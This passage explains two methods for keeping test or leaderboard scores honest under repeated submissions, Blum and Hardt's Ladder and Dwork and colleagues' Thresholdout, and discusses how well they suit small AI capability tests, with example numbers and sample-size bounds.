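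Blum and Hardt designed the *Ladder* for competition leaderboards, where participants submit many entries and adjust them to the feedback. It compares each new score with the best one reported so far. If the new score is better by more than a chosen margin, the Ladder reports it, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. With a margin of 5 points, scores of 50, 53, 56, 54 and 62 would appear as 50, 50, 55, 55 and 60. This hides small fluctuations from participants, so they can't exploit them.

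In one experiment, Blum and Hardt attacked a leaderboard by submitting random guesses, keeping those that scored better than chance and combining them by majority vote. The combined entry was no better than chance on new data, but an ordinary leaderboard gave it a strongly inflated score, while the Ladder inflated its score only slightly. On 1,785 real entries from a Kaggle contest with little overfitting, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard, so using it did little harm.

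The Ladder is poorly suited to small capability tests. With 100 tasks, 20 checkpoints and a margin of 10 points, its proven bound at 95% confidence allows an error of more than 70 percentage points. The Ladder also estimates only the best result so far, so a developer learns little about a later checkpoint that scores lower. Running a separate Ladder for each of several teams requires a larger test. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

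*Thresholdout*, also from Dwork and colleagues, uses two sets of data, one that the analyst can study freely and one that stays locked. In a capability test, these could be a practice set and a secret set. For each checkpoint, the procedure does the following:

1. Compare the scores on the two sets.
2. If they differ by less than a limit, such as 4 points plus some random noise, report the practice score.
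3. If they differ by more, report the secret score with random noise added, and use up one unit of a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

As long as the two scores agree, the developer learns almost nothing about the secret tasks. Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the benefit with 10,000 locked examples that had random labels, so no method could truly exceed 50% accuracy. An analyst who used the locked examples to help select 500 variables, then tested the result on the same examples, measured over 63% accuracy. Thresholdout prevented this overfitting.

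That experiment used looser settings than the proof requires. Even with a budget of one, the proof guarantees an error below 10 points for 20 checkpoints with 95% confidence only if there are more than a million secret tasks. A developer with that many could give each checkpoint over 50,000 tasks of its own and would have no reason to reuse any.
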